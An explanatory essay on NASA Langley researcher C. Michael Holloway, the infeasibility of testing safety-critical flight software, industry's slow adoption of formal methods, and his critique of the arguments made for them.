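# C. Michael Holloway on formal methods and why industry has been slow to use them

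## Safety-critical flight software and the NASA Langley formal methods program

C. Michael Holloway is a research engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center in Hampton, Virginia. He works on safety-critical software, meaning software whose failure could kill or injure people, mostly for flying aircraft. In the 1990s he belonged to a small Langley team that developed formal methods, which are mathematically based techniques for specifying, designing and checking software or hardware. In August 1992 he gave a tutorial on code verification at a NASA workshop for the aerospace industry. He later examined why so few engineers used formal methods. He and Ricky Butler, the team's leader, wrote about the practical obstacles in 1996, and a year later Holloway criticized the logic of the arguments advocates made for the methods. He has since studied how people argue that aviation software is safe and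 how regulators come to approve it.

The technical argument behind all of this, which the Langley team had worked out by the early 1990s, is that no feasible amount of testing can show that flight software is as reliable as it has to be.

### What formal methods are

Engineers calculate how a wing will behave before anyone builds it. Formal methods aim to do the same for digital systems, using logic and discrete mathematics instead of calculus. A specification states in mathematical language what the system must do, and formal verification means proving that a design or program meets that specification. Butler and Johnson (1993), in *Formal Methods for Life-Critical Software*, distinguish three levels of rigor: writing only the specification, adding proofs on paper, and checking each step of those proofs with a program called a theorem prover.

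Their teaching example is an electronic phone book. Slightly simplified, the specification runs:

- A *book* is a function that gives, for every name, a set of phone numbers, which may be empty.
- *Find*(book, name) = book(name).
- *Add*(book, name, number) = the same book, except that the name now has the set book(name) ∪ {number}.
- *Delete*(book, name) = the same book, except that the name now has the empty set.

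One property the designer would want is that a number, once added, can be found again:

number ∈ *Find*(*Add*(book, name, number), name)

The proof takes two steps. The right-hand side is the enlarged book's entry for that name, by the definition of *Find*. That entry is book(name) ∪ {number}, by the definition of *Add*, so it contains the number. PVS, a theorem prover from the California research institute SRI International, completed the proof in under four seconds.

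The proof doesn't depend on a particular book, name or number, so it covers all of the infinitely many combinations, while a thousand tests would cover only a thousand.

Butler and Johnson then tried to prove a property that looks just as obvious, that adding a number to a name and then deleting the name gives back the original book. PVS could not complete the proof because the specification did not guarantee that the name had no numbers to begin with. If the name already has a number, *Delete* removes it along with the new one. A tester who always used names without numbers would never have seen the property fail.

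A proof of this sort shows that a design meets its specification, but not that the specification is what the users wanted. It covers the running code only if someone also proves the steps between the design and the code. Butler and Johnson say that such complete verification is rare in practice, and they recommend using formal methods on the most critical parts of a system.

### How long a test would have to run

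Flight computers fail because parts wear out or break, or because designers make mistakes. Redundancy protects against broken parts fairly well. Software has no physical parts to break, so all its failures come from design flaws, which are mistakes in how the system was conceived that make it do the wrong thing under some conditions.

Life-critical systems are usually required to have a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) asked how much testing it would take to establish such a figure. If each input has the same probability p of triggering a flaw and the program handles K inputs an hour, the chance of running for T hours without a failure is (1 − p)^(KT). For small p, this is very nearly e^(−λT), where λ = Kp is the failure rate per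 hour.

If λ is 10⁻⁹, the average wait for a first failure is 1/λ, or 10⁹ hours. That is about 114,000 years.

The tester might instead accept a long run with no failures. For 99% confidence that the failure rate λ is no worse than 10⁻⁹ per hour, the run must be long enough that a program with exactly that rate would have only a 1% chance of completing it without failure. If T is the length of the run, then e^(−λT) = 0.01, which gives T = ln(100)/λ, or about 4.6 × 10⁹ hours (roughly 525,000 years). Testing many copies at once divides the time, but 10,000 copies would still need more than fifty years, and Butler and Finelli remark that budgets for fault-tolerant systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

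They also checked whether testers could save time by fitting a curve to a program's improvement as bugs are removed, then extrapolating. For one experimental program, they calculated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the curve reached the required level, and that finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. Slow systems are an exception. If a program needs only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing takes a little over a year. Flight control systems don't fall under this exception because they take ten or more inputs a second.

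### Why separate versions do not rescue the estimate

Design diversity seems to avoid the problem because no single version of the software has to be extraordinarily good. Separate teams each write a version, the versions run side by side, and a vote among them masks errors.

Suppose three versions of a program each fail with probability p of one in a million per execution. The vote goes wrong when at least two fail together, and if they fail independently, the chance of that is about 3p², or 3 × 10⁻¹². At one execution per second, Butler and Finelli get a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸ for an hour's flight, from components that anyone could test. This estimate depends entirely on the independence assumption, because without it the same three versions could have a system failure probability anywhere from zero to about 10⁻².

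In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California at Irvine tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students at the two universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it among themselves. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

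The programs were individually good. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight versions failed at once. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code, calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 cases of two or more versions failing together. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

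The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is false at limited numerical precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle one is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either mistake. They guessed that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working independently still make mistakes in the same places.

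They cautioned that the result concerned one application and programs of at most about a thousand lines, and that most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. However, the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. They wrote that the method might still work, but less well than the theory predicted.

Recent experiments with AI-written code have produced similar results. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents and ran the 48 versions that passed the acceptance tests on a million inputs. Versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting still helped: the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three, and about two thirds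 of the possible groups never failed. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve language models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five versions gave less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed.

So diversity does seem to make software better, but even a long experiment can't realistically show that it achieves a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Knight and Leveson estimated that a million of their test cases represented about twenty years of operation, and a failure-free run of that length is still more than 25,000 times too short to support that rate. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the versions fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would most likely reveal no joint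 failure. An engineer who took that as proof of independence would estimate the system's failure rate at 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, when it was really about 10⁻⁷.

The Langley team concluded that designers should focus on fault avoidance, the methods intended to prevent design flaws, and that formal methods were the most rigorous of these. Holloway repeated this rationale in *Why Engineers Should Consider Formal Methods* (1997) to criticize it. Butler and Finelli had already conceded that if no experiment can measure reliability at this level, then none can show that formal verification beats design diversity there either. The choice between them has to rest on extrapolation or some other kind of reasoning.

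### From SIFT to the Reliable Computing Platform

Langley's first large attempt at formal verification came before most of this argument. In the late 1970s, according to a NASA slide presentation, the center had a contract with SRI and the engineering company Bendix to build SIFT (Software Implemented Fault Tolerance), a fault-tolerant flight computer with six processors and a reliability goal of 10⁻⁹. A further contract paid SRI to prove the operating system correct. *Design verification of SIFT*, a report on that work, describes a chain of increasingly detailed specifications, from what reliability means in flight control to conditions on individual procedures in the Pascal code, with proofs checked by machine.

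SIFT arrived at Langley in 1981. The main goal of the verification project was a verified operating system for a distributed, real-time avionics computer. Butler (2002), in *Formal Methods at NASA Langley*, records the project as a failure because it did not reach that goal, but he adds that it produced important results in computer science. One was a method for keeping the clocks of several processors synchronized when some of the clocks are faulty. Another was Byzantine agreement, which lets the working processors settle on one value even if a broken one sends different values to different neighbors. SRI International (2025) says Byzantine agreement later became a basis of blockchains.

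Butler led the Langley program from 1989, according to NASA. NASA's September 1992 overview of the program lists an in-house team of six civil servants and one contractor. It also lists five-year contracts, worth up to about $2.5 million each, with three outside research groups: SRI, Computational Logic Inc. and Odyssey Research Associates. Boeing also had a contract.

Their central project was the Reliable Computing Platform, a design for a fault-tolerant computer that would run flight-control programs. The team described it in layers. At the top, the computer looks like one processor that never fails. The next layer down has several processors that run the same tasks and vote on the results, and lower layers add communication, timing and memory. The main theorem is that, as long as a majority of the processors are working in each time frame, the replicated machine computes exactly what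 the single perfect processor would. The team also established conditions under which the machine recovers from a temporary fault within a bounded time. They proved the upper layers on paper and later checked the proofs with EHDM, an SRI theorem prover. Holloway co-wrote the 1994 report on the third phase with Butler and Ben Di Vito.

This design uses voting only to protect against physical faults, because processors with separate power supplies and electrical isolation can reasonably be expected to fail independently. The platform relies on proof to protect against design flaws.

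### Taking the methods to industry

The Langley team also wanted American aerospace companies to use formal methods. *NASA Langley's Research and Technology-Transfer Program in Formal Methods* (Butler, Carreño and colleagues, 2002) describes the plan. The team would find an interested person at a company, and NASA would pay its own formal methods researchers to work on one of the company's real designs. If the results looked good, the company would start an internal program.

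Probably the best-known case is the AAMP5, a commercial microprocessor from Collins Commercial Avionics. Earlier chips in the same family were already in use on Boeing airliners. Starting in 1993, Collins and SRI used PVS to specify part of the chip at two levels, describing what each instruction should do and how data moves between the chip's registers to do it. They then proved that the microcode, the built-in routines that carry out the instructions, was correct for a representative subset of the instructions. Steven Miller of Collins and Mandayam Srivas of SRI summarized the results in *Third NASA Langley Formal Methods Workshop*, the proceedings Holloway compiled in 1995.

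The project found four errors. Two were previously unknown, and the researchers found them while writing the specification, before they had proved anything. Collins had planted the other two as a test, and the proofs exposed both. One was a real error that Collins had discovered only after first manufacturing the chip, and the other was designed by Collins to get past reviews, testing and simulation. This is decent evidence that the method can catch errors that ordinary checking misses, but two planted errors in part of one chip are too few to show how often it does.

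Another case came from Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, which had built fault-tolerant computers for NASA and the Army for over two decades. Odyssey Research Associates used a tool named Clio to specify and verify the "scoreboard", a key circuit of Draper's parallel processor. The work uncovered design errors that Draper had not known about. The chip was Draper's first to work without any visible error on its first fabrication. Draper credited both formal methods and its new circuit-design tools, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

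As with the AAMP5, much of the benefit in other projects came from writing precise specifications. When a NASA team specified the Space Shuttle's mature Jet Select requirements in 1993, it raised 46 issues, including several minor errors, while doing hardly any proofs.

Some of this took hold at Rockwell Collins, which hired a full-time formal methods expert in the fall of 1996 and had four engineers skilled in the methods by 2002. The team also tried to persuade regulators, since an aircraft maker gains little from a technique that doesn't count toward approval. Finelli and Di Vito helped get formal methods included as an alternative means of compliance in DO-178B, the guidance that aviation regulators accept as a basis for approving airborne software.

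The program still exists, but its emphasis has changed. NASA's current page for it is mostly about air traffic management, unmanned aircraft and verification tools. One project, DAIDALUS, is a library of formally verified algorithms that help unmanned aircraft detect and avoid other traffic. Fault tolerance and certification are still listed as research areas. NASA's team page lists Butler and Di Vito as previous members.

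## The 1996 view: practical obstacles keep industry from using formal methods

By the mid-1990s the Langley team had run several successful trials with companies, but few engineers in industry routinely used formal methods. In April 1996 the magazine *IEEE Computer* published *An Invitation to Formal Methods*, in which Hossein Saiedian collected short articles by sixteen contributors. His premise was that developers of medical, air traffic and space systems need methods that offer a high degree of assurance. Holloway and Butler contributed a two-page article, "Impediments to Industrial Use of Formal Methods".

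A year later Holloway grouped that article with other opinion pieces, case studies and small experiments that had all asked why engineers did not routinely use existing formal techniques and tools. He thought they all assumed that formal methods had been proved to be a good idea and that the problems were in the details. The causes he found in this literature were inadequate tools, developers who knew too little mathematics, poor fit with current techniques, high costs and overselling by advocates. Later writers also cite the 1996 article when discussing poor communication between theorists and practitioners, which they think helps explain why universities teach formal methods that engineers rarely apply.

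Holloway (2017) recalled in *Bursting the anti formal methods bubble*, a message to a system safety mailing list, that he "fully supported the main points" of the article. He was less happy with its prose because the review process had "dulcified" most of his rhetorically interesting sentences.

The Langley team's program followed the same diagnosis. NASA's *Transferring Formal Methods Technology* describes adoption as a significant change of philosophy for many companies, and industry's skepticism as the natural reaction to any new technology. Besides the joint projects, the team set up funding in 1993 for small businesses to turn formal methods into commercial tools. This approach makes sense if formal methods are sound and engineers only need to see them work and get better tools.

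### The fictions of 1994

In November 1994, less than two years before the article, Holloway chaired a panel called "Formal Methods Fact vs. Fiction" at a conference on the programming language Ada. NASA's *TRI-Ada '94 Formal Methods Panel Summary* lists nine "fictitious statements" for the panelists to correct, including that formal methods require lots of education and training, are too expensive to use in practice, and do not scale to real problems. Soon afterwards, however, the literature attributed industry's slow adoption to high costs and developers' weak mathematics.

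The two positions are compatible if the fictions are read as absolute statements. One success on a real product, such as the AAMP5 microprocessor, is enough to refute the claim that formal methods do not scale to real problems. But NASA helped pay for that work and SRI supplied much of the expertise, so it doesn't show that another company could afford to do the same with its own staff.

Several of the other fictions concern what formal methods are. An engineer who thinks that formal methods consist only of theorem proving, or that a project must use them everywhere or not at all, will expect them to cost much more than they need to. The Shuttle project had already found errors with hardly any proofs.

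One fiction, that formal methods guarantee perfection, came from advocates. According to the summary, over-zealous supporters and detractors both made claims they could not support. The panel was sympathetic to formal methods, however. Its three speakers came from Langley's program and two research firms that held NASA contracts, and none worked for an aircraft manufacturer.

### Why chip designers adopted them sooner

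Chip companies were much quicker than software companies to use formal methods, though both had the same mathematics available. In *Acceptance of Formal Methods* (1996), another article in the roundtable, David Dill of Stanford University and John Rushby of SRI named Intel, IBM, Motorola and Hewlett-Packard among the companies that had set up formal verification groups. They called the effect of formal methods on mainstream software "disappointing" and explained the difference between hardware and software mainly by cost.

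In their model, a company will switch to a new method if the benefits exceed the costs by enough to justify the risk. Traditional formal methods did badly on this test because they seemed to require a lot of highly skilled labor and might delay the product, in return for a possible gain in quality. Companies most wanted to spend less on checking and to reach the market sooner.

Chip companies were already spending heavily on checking their designs before the division error in Intel's Pentium processor. Validating a new microprocessor typically took as many people as designing it, and simulations ran for months on rooms full of workstations. Anyone could reproduce the Pentium error, and it cost more than $400 million. Dill and Rushby say it was neither the first nor the worst processor bug, but it had a known cost.

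The technique that helped most was largely automatic. It treats a design as a set of interacting machines, each with finitely many states. In its basic form, a program starts from the initial states, works out every state reachable in one step, then every state reachable from those, and continues until it finds no new ones. At each state it checks whether something forbidden has happened. If it has, the program can print the steps that led there, and the designer has a bug to fix. Tools that list the states one at a time could cover many millions in a few hours, while those that represent whole sets of states by formulas could sometimes cover 10¹⁰⁰.

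Real designs are often still too large to check exhaustively, so engineers check smaller versions. Dill and Rushby's example is cache coherence. Processors in a shared-memory computer keep their own copies of data, and a protocol must keep those copies consistent. Engineers can check such a protocol with only four processors, one cache line (the unit of memory that is copied) and two possible data values. Even this reduced version has many millions of states, but the program can examine all of them, whereas simulation of the full design examines only a tiny fraction. Researchers used this method to find errors in two published protocol standards, Futurebus+ and the Scalable Coherent Interface.

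Finding no errors in the small version does not prove that the full design is correct. Dill and Rushby accepted this because, unlike the Langley team, they were not trying to meet an extreme reliability target. They wanted tools that found bugs simulation had missed, at a price a manager could compare with the cost of each bug. They observed that engineers are much less impressed by a tool that "simply blesses a design" after a lot of work.

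It is uncertain how far this carries over to software. Hardware is easier to analyze because it generally has no pointers, no potentially unbounded loops and no processes created while the system runs. Its designers also reuse a small number of elements, so people who learn to verify a pipeline can apply that knowledge to many chips. Mistakes also cost more once a company has manufactured the chip. Dill and Rushby still thought that formal methods could also succeed on selected software. They suggested targets such as fault tolerance and timing in distributed systems, which were close to what Langley was already working on.

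This was partly borne out. By 2007, *Automated Formal Methods Enter the Mainstream*, by Rushby, described formal techniques packaged inside tools that many kinds of engineers could use. But according to Chiari and colleagues (2025), formal methods have been part of the standard tools for chip design for decades, while in software they were for a long time largely confined to niches such as railways, aerospace, cars and some operating systems. Dill and Rushby's account would predict their use in these niches, because failure there is exceptionally expensive.

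### What engineers told the surveys

Gibble, Knight and colleagues (1997) pointed out in *Formal Verification* that few data supported the usual explanations for industry's slow adoption of formal methods: longer development, difficult mathematics, inadequate tools and incompatible software. They wrote a formal specification of a safety-critical application in PVS, evaluated how it went, and concluded that many impediments to routine use remained. This was a direct trial, but it covered only one application and one tool.

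The survey closest to Holloway's own field, *Study on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* (Davis, 2013), came sixteen years later. Jennifer Davis of Rockwell Collins interviewed 31 people at nine organizations in American aerospace: NASA, the Army, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Honeywell, Rockwell Collins, Galois and Wind River. Fourteen were experts in formal methods, nine were novices, five were users and three managed users. The Air Force Research Laboratory paid for the study. Davis asked each person an open question about the current barriers to adoption and sorted the 120 comments into nine categories.

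Education came first, with 27 comments from 20 people, followed by tools and then by what Davis called the industrial environment, meaning schedules, contracts and changes of personnel. The more frequent comments within each category were these:

| Category | Comments, with the number of times interviewees made them |
|---|---|
| Education | General education needed (7); experts needed (6); training in applying the methods needed (6); training in evaluating the results for certification needed (3) |
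| Tools | Hard to use (5); do not work together (4); do not fit the tools that developers already have (3); too little automation (3) |
| Industrial environment | Analysis takes too long for the project's schedule (3) |
| Engineering | Uncertain requirements (4) |
| Certification | No credit for formal methods (4); authorities reluctant to change (3) |
| Misconceptions | Skepticism, sometimes after past failures (3); too much theory and too little application (3) |
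| Scalability | A way to scale up the approach needed (7) |
| Evidence | Decision makers see no advantage over testing (7) |
| Cost | Too expensive or too risky (5) |

Nineteen years after the 1994 panel had called the training, cost and scaling problems fictions, interviewees, most of whom knew formal methods well, still listed all three. Davis found that earlier surveys had not emphasized education. By education, the interviewees partly meant that managers should know what formal analysis is and what it is good for, so the category covers persuasion as well as skill.

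Eighteen of the 31 said that their organization's use of formal methods had grown over the previous five years, and only two said that it had shrunk. Davis also reports that the tools performed much better and could handle much more complexity. Research money kept going into more powerful analysis, while nobody was funding better user interfaces or links between tools.

These numbers don't measure how common each obstacle is in industry, because Davis chose organizations and people for their known interest in formal methods or experience with them. Of the 31, 11 worked for Rockwell Collins, Davis's employer and NASA's partner since the AAMP5. Engineers who had considered the methods and rejected them were unlikely to be included.

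The number of comments about a barrier is also a poor measure of its importance. Only five people complained that the tools were hard to use, but three of them named no other barrier, so a better interface might have been enough for them. Someone who listed six problems may have had one decisive reason or none. Interviews like these also record only what people believe is holding adoption back. Finding out whether training would affect adoption would require training engineers at some companies and comparing them with engineers at others.

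Results from larger samples are broadly similar. Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020), in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, received 216 responses to an online questionnaire for professionals in Europe and North America. The respondents intended to use formal methods more and thought them useful, but found them hard to use, and scalability, skills and education again stood out as challenges. An online survey probably attracts people who already care about the topic. This one also questioned people at only one point in time, so it could not show whether they went on to use formal methods more.

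Bicarregui, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2009) instead reviewed 62 industrial projects from about 25 years. They too found problems with tools, training and evidence, and more specifically with getting a company from its first use of formal methods to its second. Davis's interviewees did not regard missing evidence about the cost of repeated use as a barrier, perhaps because their organizations had mostly got past that stage. A review of completed projects also leaves out companies that never started one.

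### Holloway's verdict in 2017

In his October 2017 message, Holloway wrote that the 1996 article, like many others in the roundtable, could be republished unchanged and "be as accurate in 2017 as in 1996". The surveys partly support him, since engineers were still making much the same complaints. But the growth in use and the better tools that Davis reported suggest that some things had changed.

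Holloway also described an invited talk that a well-known supporter of formal methods had given a little over a decade earlier, at a conference sponsored by the FAA and NASA. The audience was about 200 to 250 engineers, managers and officials who approve aviation systems. According to Holloway, the speaker was condescending, knew little about how companies develop and check commercial software, and hinted that people who did not use formal methods were behaving unethically. Many of the listeners had arrived thinking that formal approaches might help them, and nearly all left "thoroughly repulsed by the very idea". Better tools would not have removed this obstacle, though the account is only Holloway's recollection of one talk.

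Galois, whose business is formal methods, explains in *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* that a developer can run a few tests, find a few bugs, then write more tests and find more. Formal methods rarely give results so quickly. They do better at high levels of correctness, but Galois has found that few customers want to pay for those levels. Testing is therefore the better choice in the comparison that Dill and Rushby described, except where failure would have very serious consequences or the formal tool is nearly as easy to run as a test.

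### What AI-written proofs could change

Companies in many industries now use formal methods at every stage from drafting requirements to monitoring finished systems, but most programmers still don't use them routinely. Huisman, Gurov and Malkis found in *Formal Methods From Academia to Practice* (2020) that many success stories had not led to systematic use in everyday software development, even though aviation standards accept formal methods as part of certification.

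AI could greatly reduce the labor of writing proofs. For example, a company could ask an AI model to prove that no input up to a set size can crash a software library with a memory error. A separate program would check every step of the proof, so the company would not have to trust the model's reasoning.

Such a model would address several complaints in Davis's survey. The project would need fewer experts and less time, and the prover's awkward interface would matter less. By Dill and Rushby's test, falling costs should lead companies that had sensibly declined formal methods to adopt them.

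Developers must also decide what to prove. In *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods*, Hillel Wayne notes that they can take some requirements for granted, since no customer wants random crashes or security holes. For most other requirements, Wayne argues, people think in human terms and often do not know what the specification should be. His example is a program that should "distinguish parks from birds". A person can show pictures of each, but these examples do not define the difference.

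Flight software is less vague than that, but it has the same difficulty. A model could draft the specification as well as the proof, but an engineer who understands the aircraft would then have to read the draft and notice what is missing. Four of the comments from Davis's interviewees were about uncertain requirements, which making proofs easier to produce does not settle.

Regulators also have to accept the result. The people Davis interviewed said that certification authorities were unfamiliar with the techniques and needed training to evaluate them, and that nobody was sure how to qualify the tools, which means showing a regulator that their output is reliable. The interviewees also wanted authorities in different countries to agree on how much credit to give a proof, and wondered whether an approval based on formal analysis would stand up in court. More proofs might make regulators more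 familiar with them, but would also add to the workload of the few officials who can evaluate them.

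## The 1997 view: the usual argument for formal methods is flawed

In October 1997 Holloway presented a different explanation at the Digital Avionics Systems Conference, where he expected an audience of engineers. Earlier writers on slow adoption, including Butler and Holloway in 1996, had assumed that advocates had already proved formal methods to be a good idea. In *Why Engineers Should Consider Formal Methods*, Holloway asked whether advocates had done so. He quoted the software researcher Bertrand Meyer, who had written in 1995 that "all the best minds in the field" saw the need for more mathematics. Holloway replied that many of the best minds among practicing engineers rejected formal methods.

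Holloway first described the problem abstractly. One group argues for an assertion, and a second group denies it, by its actions if not in words. Here the first group is the advocates of formal methods, the second is engineers in industry, and the assertion is that software engineers should use appropriate formal methods. If the assertion is false, the second group is right to deny it. If it is true, they are still justified in denying it when the arguments are insufficient. Since no argument can prove a false assertion, Holloway concluded that he only had to examine the arguments.

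"Justified in denying" is too strong if taken literally. A bad argument for a claim is no reason to think the claim false, so an engineer who has heard only bad arguments should withhold judgment. But these engineers were deciding whether to spend money on an unfamiliar technique, and without a good reason to spend it, they were justified in not doing so. Holloway also treats everyone who doesn't use formal methods as denying that they should be used. Some engineers may have accepted the claim but lacked the budget, so a better argument would not have helped them.

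### Fifteen propositions

Holloway took the usual argument from his own team's publications, some of which he had co-written, and from reports John Rushby wrote for Langley. The argument starts with the poor state of software. According to a 1994 magazine article he quoted, the average development project overran its schedule by half, and companies cancelled two large systems for every six they put into operation.

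The argument's next premise is that software, unlike most physical systems, is not continuous. In a continuous system, a small change in the input produces a small change in the output, so an engineer who has tested a beam under two loads can estimate how it will behave under a load in between. In software, a small change in the input can send the program down a different path and produce a completely different output.

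Without the supporting prose, the argument has fifteen propositions:

1. Software is bad (P1). It differs from physical systems in at least two ways (P2): it is discontinuous (P3) and complex (P4).
2. Complexity results in design flaws (P5), so software has design flaws (P6). Engineers must handle them (P7).
3. There are three ways to handle design flaws: testing, design diversity and fault avoidance (P8). Because software is discontinuous, testing is inadequate (P9) and so is design diversity (P10). Engineers must therefore use fault avoidance (P11).
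4. No other kind of fault avoidance is as rigorous as formal methods (P12), and more rigor makes a method more promising (P13). Formal methods are therefore the most promising kind of fault avoidance (P14).
5. Software engineers should therefore use appropriate formal methods (P15).

Holloway disliked the length of the usual argument. He thought some people reject a complicated argument without studying it, while others accept it because it is complicated and then give up when practical difficulties arise.

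P1 and P2 do nothing to establish the conclusion. P1 may get an audience's attention, but a listener who doubts that software is so bad may stop listening. P2 only introduces the two differences that follow it. The conclusion rests directly on four propositions: software has design flaws (P6), engineers must handle them (P7), they must use fault avoidance to do so (P11), and formal methods are the most promising kind of fault avoidance (P14).

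Holloway considered P6 indisputable, since anyone who has used a computer for a few minutes has seen it confirmed. He accepted P7 for the most important systems, such as avionics, reactor control and anti-lock brakes, though a flaw in a computer game or a video recorder might have no serious consequences.

The software engineer Will Larson called this reasoning about P7 somewhat naive. In *Comments on "Why Engineers Should Consider Formal Methods"*, Larson points out that in companies above a certain size, managers rather than developers usually decide which flaws to fix, and they choose the ones that demonstrably harm the business. This objection to P7 fails because P7 is about what safety requires, and a flaw in a braking system is just as dangerous if a manager decides to leave it in. It is a better objection to Holloway's diagnosis, because even a perfect argument addressed to engineers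 may change little if managers decide how to spend the money.

### The case against testing and design diversity

The argument reaches P11 by eliminating the alternatives. Holloway thought this was unnecessary, because even the most ardent supporters of testing or design diversity don't want engineers to abandon fault avoidance. He also thought it was risky, because people unconvinced by the criticism of testing might ignore the rest of the argument.

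He gave up a reason to spend a lot on preventing flaws here. If the elimination works, engineers cannot rely on testing or diversity for the most critical software. The proposition that everyone accepts requires only some fault avoidance, and careful design reviews would satisfy that.

The fifteen propositions are also weaker than the prose they summarize. In the prose, Holloway writes that testing may be good enough for systems with low reliability requirements and is infeasible only for the most demanding ones, but P9 omits that qualification. P10 rests entirely on discontinuity, although in the prose he also cites experiments in which separately written programs failed together, and the impossibly long tests needed to establish independence. Discontinuity does not explain those experiments, because Knight and Leveson's programmers made mistakes in the same difficult places and could have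 done so in a program whose output changed smoothly. Refuting P3 would therefore not be enough to defend design diversity.

P3 is only partly true. In *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*, Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012) showed that many everyday programs are continuous. For example, sorting the list 3, 9, 5 gives 3, 5, 9. If each number changes by 1, to give 4, 8, 6, the sorted list is 4, 6, 8, and each entry has again changed by 1. A program is K-Lipschitz if a change of at most ε in its input changes its output by at most Kε. K is 1 for sorting and N for a program that finds the length of the shortest route through a network with N links.

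The main cause of jumps is branching, where a program does one thing if a condition holds and another if it doesn't. A branch is harmless if both sides give the same result at the point where the program switches between them. For example, the absolute value of x is x above zero and −x below it, and the two agree at zero. Chaudhuri and colleagues built a largely automatic method that proves each side of a branch is continuous, then checks that the sides agree wherever a tiny change could switch the program from one to the other. But the same network program can jump if it also outputs the route, since a tiny change in one link can make a different route the shortest. They say complete software systems are rarely continuous.

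If a program's K is known, a tester can use one test result to bound the outputs for nearby inputs, which is part of what engineers can do with beams. Every input within ε of the tested input gives an output within Kε of the tested output. But the tester needs a proof that the program has that K, and producing the proof is a use of formal methods.

*Technical Perspective*, a commentary published with the article, suggests that testing works fairly well without such proofs because programmers prefer abstractions that are easy to understand and so "naturally strive toward continuity". That may well be true of ordinary software, but it doesn't much help someone who needs a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, because at that level the rare exceptions matter most.

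Larson's other objection was also to P3. A function without side effects changes nothing outside itself, and Larson suggests that if such functions also check their inputs, programmers can predict their behavior for all possible inputs. *Comments on "Why Engineers Should Consider Formal Methods"* gives a two-line Erlang example that checks that its input is a list and then adds an item to the front. Larson argues that programmers could test such units separately and still expect them to work together.

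Freedom from side effects makes programs easier to analyze, but it doesn't make them continuous. A function that returns "climb" above some altitude and "descend" below it can have no side effects, and its output still jumps. Testing it at two altitudes doesn't reveal where the switch happens. Larson's example is predictable because anyone can read the definition and see what it does to every list. That reasoning is a small informal proof, much like the one for the phone book, and requires no testing.

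Discontinuity does not clearly favor formal methods either. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis gave the "absence of continuity" as one reason formal verification is hard to justify and manage. If a small edit can greatly change a program's behavior, a proof about the old version may not carry over to the new one.

### Why rigor is not yet promise

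The remaining proposition is that formal methods are the most promising kind of fault avoidance (P14). Holloway said the usual argument begs the question on this point. All the benefits that advocates claim for formal methods come from the rigor these methods enforce, so an engineer who doubts formal methods already doubts that the extra rigor is worth having. P13 is just an unsupported claim that it is. Holloway's example of the fallacy is that volleyball is more fun than baseball because baseball is not as fun as volleyball. The reasoning is valid, since every statement follows from itself, but it gives someone who prefers baseball no reason to change their mind.

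P13 and P14 are not quite the same claim, although Holloway says they are. P13 is about rigor in general, so someone could accept it while denying that formal methods are the most rigorous option (P12). His criticism still holds because hardly anyone in this dispute denies P12. Even engineers who reject formal methods generally agree that they are rigorous.

P13 is also doubtful as a general rule. In the Shuttle and AAMP5 projects, much of the benefit came from writing specifications, which is less rigorous than proof. Tony Hoare, who had helped found the mathematics of program proof, surveyed industrial practice in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996). He found that software had become reliable through design reviews, targeted tests and the removal of errors from products already in wide use, which are much the same techniques used for other engineering products.

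Even if P14 were true, P15 would not follow without a further premise about costs and benefits, because the most promising method of its kind may still cost more than it is worth. Holloway did not mention this gap. He wrote that the argument would be sound if the four propositions were true.

### The replacement

Holloway could have tried to repair the argument by finding independent support for P14. Instead he replaced all fifteen propositions with five:

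- Software engineers strive to be true engineers (Q1).
- A true engineer uses appropriate mathematics (Q2).
- So software engineers should use appropriate mathematics too (Q3).
- Formal methods are the mathematics of software (Q4).
- Therefore, software engineers should use appropriate formal methods (Q5).

For Q1, Holloway cited a definition from the field's first major conference, in the late 1960s, which described software engineering as the use of "sound engineering principles" to get reliable and economical software. For Q2, he cited the computer scientist David Parnas, who had written that professional engineers are expected to use mathematics to make their products reliable. He considered Q4 true by definition. He said the ideas were not new and credited them to Rushby and Parnas, but he believed the argument showed "conclusively" why engineers should consider formal methods.

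The first gap is between "strive" in Q1 and "should" in Q3. Holloway acknowledged in his appendix that the argument needs extra premises to connect them. The obvious candidate is that people who strive to be true engineers should do what true engineers do, but this kind of premise isn't true in general. Student pilots strive to be airline pilots, and airline pilots carry passengers, but student pilots should not carry passengers yet.

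A better premise would be that software engineers should do whatever makes other engineers' products reliable. Anyone making the argument would then have to show that mathematics would make software reliable, as it does wings and bridges. That is close to the assumption Holloway had just criticized in the usual argument, that rigor is promising.

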